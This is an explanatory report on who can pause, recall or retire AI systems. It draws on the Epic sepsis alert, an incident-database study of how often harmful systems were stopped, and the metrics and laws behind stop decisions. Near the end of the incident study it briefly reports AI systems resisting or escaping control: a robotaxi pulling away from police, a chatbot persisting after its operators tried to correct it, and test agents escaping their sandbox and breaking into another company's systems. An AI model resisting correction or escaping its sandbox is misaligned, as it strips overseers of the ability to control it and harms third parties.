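# Who Should Have the Power to Pause or Retire AI Systems

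## What it means to hold power over an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in use keeps running until someone with the authority and the means to stop it does so. Deciding who that should be is part of AI governance, the mix of law, contract and institutional practice through which people control how organisations build and use AI. The question arises for ordinary software, such as a program that scores welfare claims, and for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It is also a practical problem, since the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) found in *The Law of Stop* that nobody had stopped the system in roughly four-fifths of some 1,200 reported incidents of AI harm.

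The power to stop an AI system is one of four that people can hold over it. The others are to choose the measures by which they judge it, to limit how unequally it may treat different groups, and to decide when it may enter use. One tool in one hospital is enough to show how these powers differ and how easily different people end up holding them.

### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment is critical. Many US hospitals run software that calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. One such program is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records supplier Epic. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, according to *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (Liu, 2026).

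An alert of this kind can trigger treatment. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes the experience of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, who was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure was flagged for sepsis. Protocol called for intravenous fluids at once, but Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told Hart to go ahead because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

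Hart overrode one output, but the system went on scoring every other patient as before. In some hospitals, even an override needs permission. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure a sepsis alert had failed to account for a patient's leukaemia, but hospital rules required a physician's approval to set it aside. Power over the system, rather than over one of its outputs, means being able to change what happens to the next patient as well.

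### The four powers

An evaluation metric is a measurement people use to judge whether a system is fit for use. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. According to Liu, outside researchers who tested the model at an academic medical centre got 0.63. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospital patients. If 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would flag 180 people, of whom about 23 would have it.

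Whoever picks the metric for a hospital's alert tool settles much of the argument about whether the tool works. A hospital that cares most about the share of cases caught will lower the alert threshold, and its nurses will answer more false alarms, while one that cares most about the share of alerts that are correct will raise the threshold and miss more patients.

An equity constraint is a binding limit on how much a system's errors or outcomes may differ between groups of people. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) includes a fairness audit, which found that performance varied with each group's underlying rate of sepsis, with no major further difference by age, sex, race or ethnicity. That is reassuring, but the audit only measured differences and set no limit on them. It would become a constraint if someone with authority set the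 largest permissible gap (say, five percentage points in the share of cases caught) and attached a consequence to exceeding it.

Control over release is the power to decide when and on what conditions a system may enter use. No public body exercised this power over the original Epic model. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that the tool did not have to pass review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. Epic, and then each hospital, made the decision. Some hospitals have set up their own approval process. Under Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, an AI tool needs a unanimous vote of the voting members present, with at least six of nine departments represented. The committee may first have a new model run in the background for six months,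 hidden from clinicians, before deciding whether it suits clinical work.

The remaining power is to suspend or retire the system. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the Epic alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses had reported receiving too many. The Michigan Medicine charter covers the admission of tools in detail but has no procedure for suspending or retiring them, so a nurse who wanted another pause would not learn from it whom to ask.

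### Words for stopping

A stop order is any binding instruction to stop operating, using or supplying a system, whoever issues it. Stop orders differ in how they affect copies that are already running, but people often don't make this distinction in everyday speech. Here, "pause" means suspension and "decommissioning" means retirement.

| Term | What ends | What happens to a sepsis tool already in hospitals |
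|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Use, until stated conditions are met | It stays installed, but staff receive no alerts |
| Withdrawal | Further supply to the market | It may go on running wherever a hospital already has it |
| Recall | Use of copies already supplied | The supplier takes it back or disables it |
| Retirement | Use, permanently | The hospital removes it for good |

The difference between withdrawal and recall matters most in practice. If Epic stopped offering its old model to new customers, nothing would change for a patient in a hospital that still ran it. Perez notes that European Union law defines recall broadly enough to include disabling a system in place. This definition extends a market regulator's power to software that is already running.

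After a model is retired, its scores remain in patients' records, and Liu argues that someone must correct or reinterpret those records. It is also not always clear whether a decision counts as a retirement. UC Davis Health tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, for about a year and then gave it up. This looked like a retirement to the nurses on the ward, but the hospital described it as a pilot that it had chosen not to adopt, which makes it a refusal of release.

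### Where the power comes from and who holds it

Authority over a system comes from a statute, a court order, a contract or an organisation's internal rules. A statute can bind people who never agreed to it, but only in the cases its drafters covered. A court order applies to the parties it names. Perez describes one from 2024 that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

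Contracts apply between the firms that sign them, and they can take effect quickly. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes how CommonSpirit Health, a chain of 150 hospitals, was renegotiating a deal for software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's terms on patient data, so a 25-member committee dropped it. Contracts also determine what a buyer can find out. In *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, a Nextgov commentary on federal purchasing, the attorney Arthur Sidney points out that an agency with weak terms may lack the logs, change notices and intervention rights it needs to control what it has bought. Internal rules, such as the Michigan charter or the UC Davis rule on overrides, are the easiest to write, but the organisation that wrote them can also change them.

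The parties that might hold power over an AI system differ in how close they are to the patient. The provider is the firm that develops the system or supplies it under its own name, here Epic. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, here the hospital. The buyer is often the deployer as well, though a hospital chain's head office may sign for hospitals that had little say. Regulators and courts act from outside. Regulators need to know a tool exists before they can stop it, so their first step may simply be to ask what is in use. In 2022 California's attorney general began writing to hospital chief executives for lists of their commercial decision tools, according to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2024).

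Auditors can only examine a system and report on it, unless a law or contract makes their findings binding. The test that produced the figure of 0.63 was published as a study, and Liu observes that publication did not require Epic or any hospital to respond by a given date.

The people an AI system affects usually hold the least power over it. A patient in septic shock cannot contest a score, and can complain about a missed alert only after the harm is done. Nurses have gained more power through collective bargaining. Beebe, who is also a union representative, used a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with management before BioButton arrived on the ward. Fortune (2026) reported that about 10,500 nurses in New York ratified contracts with AI protections in February 2026. NYSNA's *Victory*, the union's announcement, calls the AI safeguards in its members' contracts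 the first of their kind there. A right to be heard is still well short of a veto, and UC Davis went ahead with its BioButton pilot.

Hospitals often divide responsibility for AI tools. In a 2024 survey published by ASTP/ONC, the US government's health-technology office, 74 percent of hospitals using predictive AI named more than one body as accountable for evaluating it. The most common answer was a dedicated committee (66 percent), followed by department heads (60 percent). Only about half of the hospitals approached replied, and the question was about evaluation, so the figures don't show who could switch a tool off. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy notes that the final decision on buying and installing a tool may rest with senior executives or the managers of individual business units. A surgical society's white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for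 surgery* (2026), proposes putting one person in charge, a Chief Health AI Officer who vets new models, monitors their performance and may phase out the poor ones. The nurse would then know whom to call, but the decision would belong to an employee of the institution that had paid for the tool.

### Before release and after it

When power over an AI system is exercised before release, the system stays out of use unless someone acts, and its sponsor has to produce the evidence. After release, the system keeps running unless someone acts, so the burden shifts to whoever objects. Perez finds that courts and agencies mostly issue stop orders after release, once an incident has already happened. Some engineers have proposed restoring the earlier default with computer chips that stop running an AI system unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. The effect of this would depend on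 who renews it and what they know.

Even when an AI model has been carefully reviewed before launch, someone still needs the power to pause or retire it later. No test that Epic or Michigan could have run in 2019 would have included COVID-19 patients. Hospitals also change their staffing, their equipment and the way they enter data, and any of these changes can make a model that once worked unreliable. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026), a framework for heart-disease tools, therefore has the hospital approve the monitoring metrics and reporting route before launch. Its possible grounds for reassessment include unacceptable disparities between groups and clinically important missed cases.

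### A duty to stop and a power to stop others

A legal rule may oblige an organisation to stop its own use of a system or entitle one party to stop another. Perez distinguishes both from rules that require engineers to build in the capacity to halt. For example, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include a means of interruption, but no public authority may operate it. The Act separately requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to consider that the system presents a risk.

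A duty to stop oneself has a weakness, which is that the organisation that would have to stop also decides whether the trigger (the event or evidence that permits or requires a stop) has occurred. Such a trigger is self-judging. A hospital that has paid for a sepsis tool and trained its staff on it has reasons to interpret ambiguous evidence in the tool's favour. But its staff also see the ward every day, which no regulator does.

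The duty is also narrow. Michigan's pause in 2020 silenced the alerts only at Michigan, which had no authority over the other hospitals running the same model. Stopping the tool everywhere would have required action by Epic or by someone with authority over Epic.

### What a stop has to settle

Perez asks four questions about any stop: what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and no expertise is needed. Even so, for more than twenty minutes in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator without pressing the button, and he later died.

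Suppose the sepsis tool has an equally good switch. Staff can turn off the alerts within a minute, and everyone knows where the control is. That settles most of the technical question, but not all, because turning off the alerts can itself do harm. Liu cites a study of a different sepsis system, covering 590,736 monitored patients, in which deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This is an association, and the alert may not explain all of the difference, but it is reason enough to ask what will replace the alerts before turning them off.

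A hospital with a switch to turn off the system must still decide who may use it. If any nurse could, one bad night might leave the whole hospital without alerts. Allowing only the committee to use it could delay a shutdown for weeks, since the Michigan committee meets once a month.

The power to pause a system also leaves open what evidence is enough to justify using it. Reports from nurses were enough at Michigan in 2020. Liu proposes that hospitals set criteria before launch. A single grave case (a patient who goes into septic shock with no alert and suffers documented harm) would then be grounds for action without any statistics, and so would a rising rate of overrides once it crossed a set limit. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* (2026) likewise calls for public health agencies to state in advance which patterns would lead to suspension.

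A rule about whose knowledge counts is harder to write. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Kaiser replied that it tests its systems rigorously and monitors them continuously. Both statements could be true, and a decision to stop the system would depend on whether an experienced nurse's estimate is enough to open an inquiry or only the organisation's own data counts. In almost every AI law and framework that Perez examined, the knowledge that can trigger a stop comes from the regulated firm.

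A chief medical officer can order the alerts off, so it is fair to say that someone already has authority over them within a single hospital. But that authority doesn't provide the evidence needed to decide whether to turn them off, and an order at one hospital doesn't help patients elsewhere.

Once the system is off, someone must be able to review the decision to stop it, since a mistaken stop also harms patients. Someone must also permit the return to service, which is the resumption of a suspended system after a responsible person certifies that set conditions are met. No AI law or framework in Perez's survey specifies who that person is or what evidence is required. After a US government order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, access returned in stages that no statute prescribed. Perez proposes that every emergency order give reasons, lapse after a short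 period unless renewed, and state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met.

At Michigan those conditions would have depended on why the alerts had multiplied. The pandemic might have changed the mix of patients so much that the model's scores no longer meant what they had before, in which case someone needed to adjust or retrain the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* also allows that the alerts might have been accurate but too many for an overstretched staff. In that case the model needed no repair, and the alerts could return once the wards were less busy. The nurses who asked for the pause could report that there were too many alerts, but telling the two causes apart takes data on the patients and the scores, and perhaps a different person to judge it.

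## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and by whom

Pauses like the one at Michigan appear to be uncommon. The fullest evidence comes from Perez, who reviewed the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative compiles mostly from news reports. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used a snapshot from May 2026, which contains 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, with a median date of 2024.

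### Coding 1,400 incidents

Perez used 80 incidents to develop the questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them for the remaining 1,400. Each model read the database's summary of each incident and up to eight of the attached news reports, without access to the other's answers. The models first classified AI as central or incidental to the harm, a screen that removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. For each remaining incident, they recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible.

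The models agreed on the screening question in 91 percent of incidents and on what had stopped the system in 80 percent, but on feasibility in only 60 percent. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement). It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, as one does here, but the findings on feasibility are still less reliable than the count of stops.

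Perez settled the models' disagreements first by personal ruling, then by six written rules, and decided any remaining cases against the article's argument, so a disputed stop counted as a stop. Perez registered this procedure before applying it to the full set, but after both models had finished coding and Perez had reviewed their disagreements on 200 incidents, so the data could have influenced the rules. The main result barely depends on them, since 83 percent of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had no stop.

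Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen because they were hard and high-stakes, and changed the coding of five. Human coders might not have done better. In a similar exercise for *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues had two people label the reported responses to 300 incidents. The two agreed on 66 percent of the labels that either had used. A language model's labels overlapped more with each person's, at 76 and 81 percent.

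### Who stopped the systems

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A private institution's decision | 76 | Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it produced racist output |
| An agency or executive order | 58 | California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021 |
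| A court order | 41 | A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
| An infrastructure cut-off | 34 | A platform or cloud provider cuts the system off |
| A built-in technical stop | 32 | A mechanism inside the system halts it in real time |

Built-in stops, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest kind. Private institutions stopped more systems than anyone else, but in only 6 percent of all incidents. Agencies and courts together stopped systems in another 8 percent. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights claims, and 13 on private claims such as tort and contract, so suing a company has so far been a very unusual way to get its system switched off.

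A smaller study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), also found that owners do most of the stopping. It examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which succeeded, mostly because the organisation that built or used the algorithm chose to abandon it. The cases that needed a court or an agency took significantly longer. The researchers picked well-documented campaigns, so 24 out of 40 isn't a general success rate. Their "owners" include public agencies as well as firms.

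### When a stop was possible but absent

Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. None were coded as impossible to stop in principle. In 340 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

"Missing authority" here refers to what Perez calls a legal gap: the technical means to stop a system existed, but no one had the authority to require their use. The organisation running a system can usually switch it off. In almost 45 percent of the 962 incidents that *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) took from the same database, one organisation had both developed and deployed the system, so it needed no other firm's agreement to withdraw it. If an operator could have shut down its system but had no duty to, one coder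 may record the stop as available and another as absent. The two models' codes differed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Perez counted such cases as available but unused by default, so the figure of 632 is more likely too low than too high.

COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is the standard example of a legal gap because no institution had both the job of reviewing it and the power to suspend or withdraw it. For years it influenced bail and sentencing decisions in parts of the United States. In 2016, ProPublica documented a racial skew in its scores, and defendants challenged it in court. That year, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it at sentencing, subject to cautionary limits, and the US Supreme Court declined to take the case.

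The Wisconsin court was deciding one defendant's appeal and had no ongoing responsibility for whether COMPAS should stay in use. It arguably could have stopped the tool and chose not to, but even a ruling against COMPAS would have left it running in other states.

The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems, which pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with limited human supervision. This definition includes self-driving cars and patrol robots.

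| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

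In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky. No regulator or court could have helped in the seconds before the impact, and the hazard detection that might have helped did not yet exist. Vehicles account for 15 of the 51 technical gaps behind physical harms. Another 18 involve chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

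This breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall count. It was not part of the registered plan, the agentic row contains only 35 incidents, and the models' answers matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. The same caution applies to the more surprising finding that 32 percent of agentic systems were stopped, compared with 18 percent of non-agentic ones. Perez could not tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or whether those machines pose greater risks.

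The record also contains very little about systems that resist being stopped. Perez found two cases: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers even after its operators first tried to correct it. The snapshot is already becoming outdated. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries from May through July 2026, a tenth of the snapshot's size. The snapshot also predates a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

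### Testing the 80 percent figure

Any catalogue of AI failures will underrepresent systems that someone stopped in time. If a hospital switches off a faulty tool before it hurts a patient, newspapers are unlikely to report it. The database does accept near harms, so it may include some successful stops, but nobody knows how many of its entries are near harms. It also leaves out failures that nobody notices. Those systems presumably keep running, so it is unclear whether the database overstates or understates how often harmful systems are stopped.

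Richards and colleagues also point out that the database's reports are almost exclusively in English and that a handful of people have submitted hundreds each. One of these submitters told the researchers about ending the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The database could therefore easily miss an AI system's withdrawal some months later. The 80 percent figure describes publicised harms as English-language media first reported them, and can't serve as an estimate for AI systems in general.

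Perez's definition of a stop matters just as much, because it excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, bruising the child, and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident counts as one with no stop. This rule makes sense if the question is whether anyone interrupted the harm. But withdrawing a system afterward can still protect other people, and the 972 incidents include an unknown number of systems that someone withdrew in this way. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 counts as a private stop, although the pedestrian its car had struck was already dead.

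The default counted a case as a stop if the coders' disagreement about it remained unresolved. Counting those cases as no-stops instead would raise the no-stop share from 80 to about 86 percent.

The finding that authority is usually what's missing depends heavily on how deepfakes are classified. Perez classifies harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps because what's mainly lacking is a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Of the 506 legal gaps, 78 were cases where the two models disagreed and a written version of this rule settled the classification. Perez calculated that counting all 78 as technical gaps instead would cut the legal share from 80 to 68 percent.

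That test is too lenient, because the models also applied the convention on their own while coding. In 249 of the 506 cases, both models cited it among their reasons. Without those cases, legal gaps still outnumber technical ones by 257 to 126. Counting them as technical lowers the legal share to 41 percent and reverses the finding.

Each classification has some merit. Reliably screening deepfakes before they spread isn't feasible, which makes the gap look technical. But platforms can remove content once someone reports it, and a US law enacted in May 2025 requires them to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, so a legal duty can partly close the gap. Deepfakes also fit awkwardly into a study of stopping systems, because removing an image does not stop the program that made it. Richards and colleagues could identify neither a developer nor a deployer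 in 9.4 percent of incidents, and 80 percent of those involved deepfakes. In such cases there may be nobody to receive a stop order. The two-to-one ratio without the deepfake cases is a safer basis for argument than the headline ratio of four to one.

### A second count

As a partial check on a larger scale, Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to classify the reported responses to incidents in three collections, including the one Perez used. They ended up with 6,893 entries, of which between 20 and 25 percent, depending on the collection, mentioned a restriction or shutdown of the system. These percentages measure something different from Perez's 20 percent, though they are close to it. The larger study counted partial restrictions and measures that a company had only announced. It also left out 2,803 entries in which the model found no response, and including them would have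 lowered the percentage. The study used only one article per incident, usually the first, so it would miss many later shutdowns.

Its figures on legal action are more informative. Courts, police or regulators appear in 34 to 45 percent of the entries, through lawsuits, investigations, prosecutions or fines. News coverage probably inflates that share, since lawsuits are public and engineering fixes usually aren't. Perez found that a court or agency had stopped the system in 8 percent of incidents. Even so, the gap between the two figures suggests that authorities often respond to AI harm without stopping the system involved.

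### Forty governance instruments

One possible explanation is that the law rarely provides for a halt. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found a binding stop requirement in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on AI, two Chinese measures and two Korean framework acts. Perez counted provisions that empowered a public authority to order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in the ability to halt. Only three of the seven apply to a system in operation: the EU and Vietnamese laws and the older Korean act. The others apply to a service or its use. California's requirement, for example, is triggered when a licensee removes the label that marks content as AI-generated.

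The figure of seven out of forty is low partly because the forty include voluntary company policies, technical standards and statements of principle, few of which could bind anyone. They also include thirteen US state statutes on companion chatbots, counted separately although they address the same problem in similar terms. If we count only national and regional instruments and treat the chatbot statutes as one, the figure is seven out of sixteen.

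Perez left out measures against a single user, such as suspending an account, because the system keeps running for everyone else. Perez also left out general enforcement remedies, bans on particular outputs, and laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes and employment-discrimination law. This last exclusion matters most for who can stop a system. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit, and in 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Both actions are among the 58 agency and executive stops in the incident study, and neither agency needed an AI law.

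## Evaluation metrics and the thresholds that trigger a stop

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, but most AI failures are harder to see. When a sepsis model misses more patients than it should, the problem shows up only in statistics, so someone has to choose which statistics to collect and how bad they may get before the hospital switches the model off.

### From metric to decision

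To stop an AI system based on its performance, someone must choose the evaluation metric, set the threshold that triggers a stop, take the measurement and decide what to do about the result. One organisation may do all four, or several may share them.

"Threshold" can mean either the risk score above which staff get a warning about a patient (an alert threshold) or the level of performance below which the hospital suspends the whole tool (a stopping threshold). A hospital can run sepsis alerts for years without setting a stopping threshold, because the alerts require only an alert threshold to work.

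| Link in the chain | What it settles | Who controlled it for the original Epic model |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | What counts as good performance | Epic, on the model's information sheet |
| Stopping threshold | How poor performance may become | Each hospital, if it chose to set one |
| Measurement | How the tool is actually performing | Epic before sale, then any hospital that chose to check |
| Decision | Whether the alerts stay on | Each hospital, for its own patients |

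*Measure*, part of the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to define acceptable limits for a system's performance, to use testers who did not build the system, and to record the metrics they considered but did not use. An outsider can use that record to see whether a less flattering metric was available.

The choice of metric limits every later step. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that measurement choices shape what qualifies as a risk, how severe it seems and how people judge possible remedies. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people usually measure what is easy rather than what is most important.

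### The Epic sepsis model from 2018 to 2026

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an early warning could have made the most difference. It raised alerts on 6,971 patients, or about 38 for each of those 183.

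The two AUC figures differ mainly because the two teams defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though its analysis wasn't wrong.

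Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the two versions at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. A hospital where the old version scored 0.84 had much less reason to switch it off than one where it scored 0.65. Hospitals have been slow to replace the original. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it, while 95 used its successor.

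The same study shows how hard it would be to set one alert threshold for every hospital. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If a regulator had imposed Emory's threshold on Michigan, the tool would have missed many more patients. A rule could instead require every hospital to catch 60 percent of cases and let each one find its own score. Even then, 13 percent of flagged patients at Michigan would have sepsis, compared with 26 percent at Oregon Health & Science University, so Michigan's nurses would answer more than twice as many false alarms for each real case.

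Smaller choices about how to calculate a metric also change the result. The 13 percent figure is based on counting each hospital stay as one prediction. If each score above the threshold is counted separately, and is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, the figure for Michigan falls to 2 percent. Epic also recommends disregarding scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers followed that advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. There may be good technical reasons for the advice, but a metric calculated this way cannot count those patients as missed.

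Even official bodies define sepsis differently. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored it against three established definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
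| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

If a contract required suspension whenever the AUC fell below 0.87, this model would keep running under two of the definitions and be suspended under the third. The ranking of the definitions also depends on the statistic. On a measure that gives more weight to how many alerts are correct, the model scores higher under Sepsis-3 than under SEP-1, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many cases.

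### Who could write the metrics

A legislature has the best claim to decide how much harm the public should tolerate, since voters can replace its members. But legislators rarely have the expertise to specify how to measure that harm, and they may leave out harms that are hard to measure. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the National Academies workshop that when advocates asked why the law didn't cover disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

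The European Union leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards for meeting them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

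The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline published by the Council of the EU. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked their AI committee to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first standard appeared in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal effect that October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers AI providers' quality management systems. Because the standard applies to every sector, it can't set a limit on how many sepsis cases a hospital's model may miss.

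The EU postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The Commission had proposed a postponement in November 2025, citing the missing standards. A body that sets metrics can therefore delay a regulator's powers without having any legal say over them. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the organisations that draft the standards work, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

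Until the standards arrive, monitoring depends heavily on what providers write about their own products. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to state its accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Deployers must monitor the system based on those instructions. Providers usually know their systems best and can write the instructions fastest. But a hospital that relied on Epic's information sheet in 2018 would have been checking the model against a definition of sepsis that favoured the model.

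A regulator can require data from many deployers and revise a metric without new legislation. But it may design the metric for purposes other than evaluating AI systems. Medicare designed SEP-1, its sepsis care measure, to judge hospitals, so a hospital that used it to choose a sepsis tool might buy one that improves reported quality more than patient care.

Independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies, would test AI systems against standards written by someone else. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a bill along these lines, as it stood in July 2026. A state commission would write the standards, registered auditors would test for legal compliance, and the most expert auditors could assess whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. An auditor could lose its registration over a conflict of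 interest. Failing a test would not by itself make a company liable, so test results would trigger a stop only if another law or contract required it.

Independence also depends on who pays, because a tester that relies on developers for its income has a reason not to fail them. Anthropic's proposal, which the committee quotes, would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer. They would see the developer's unredacted risk reports and publish their disagreements. That would give outsiders a second measurement, though the developer would still have written the report.

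### When one body writes the test and applies it

The US government has given an intelligence agency a central role in setting and applying a test for frontier models. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

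Several agencies develop the benchmark together, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the "determination" after consulting others. It is unclear whether this means setting the general threshold or judging each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It objects that no outside party with the relevant expertise could then catch errors. If the benchmark overlooked a method of attack, a model that excelled at it would pass, and only the people who had overlooked the method would be able to notice.

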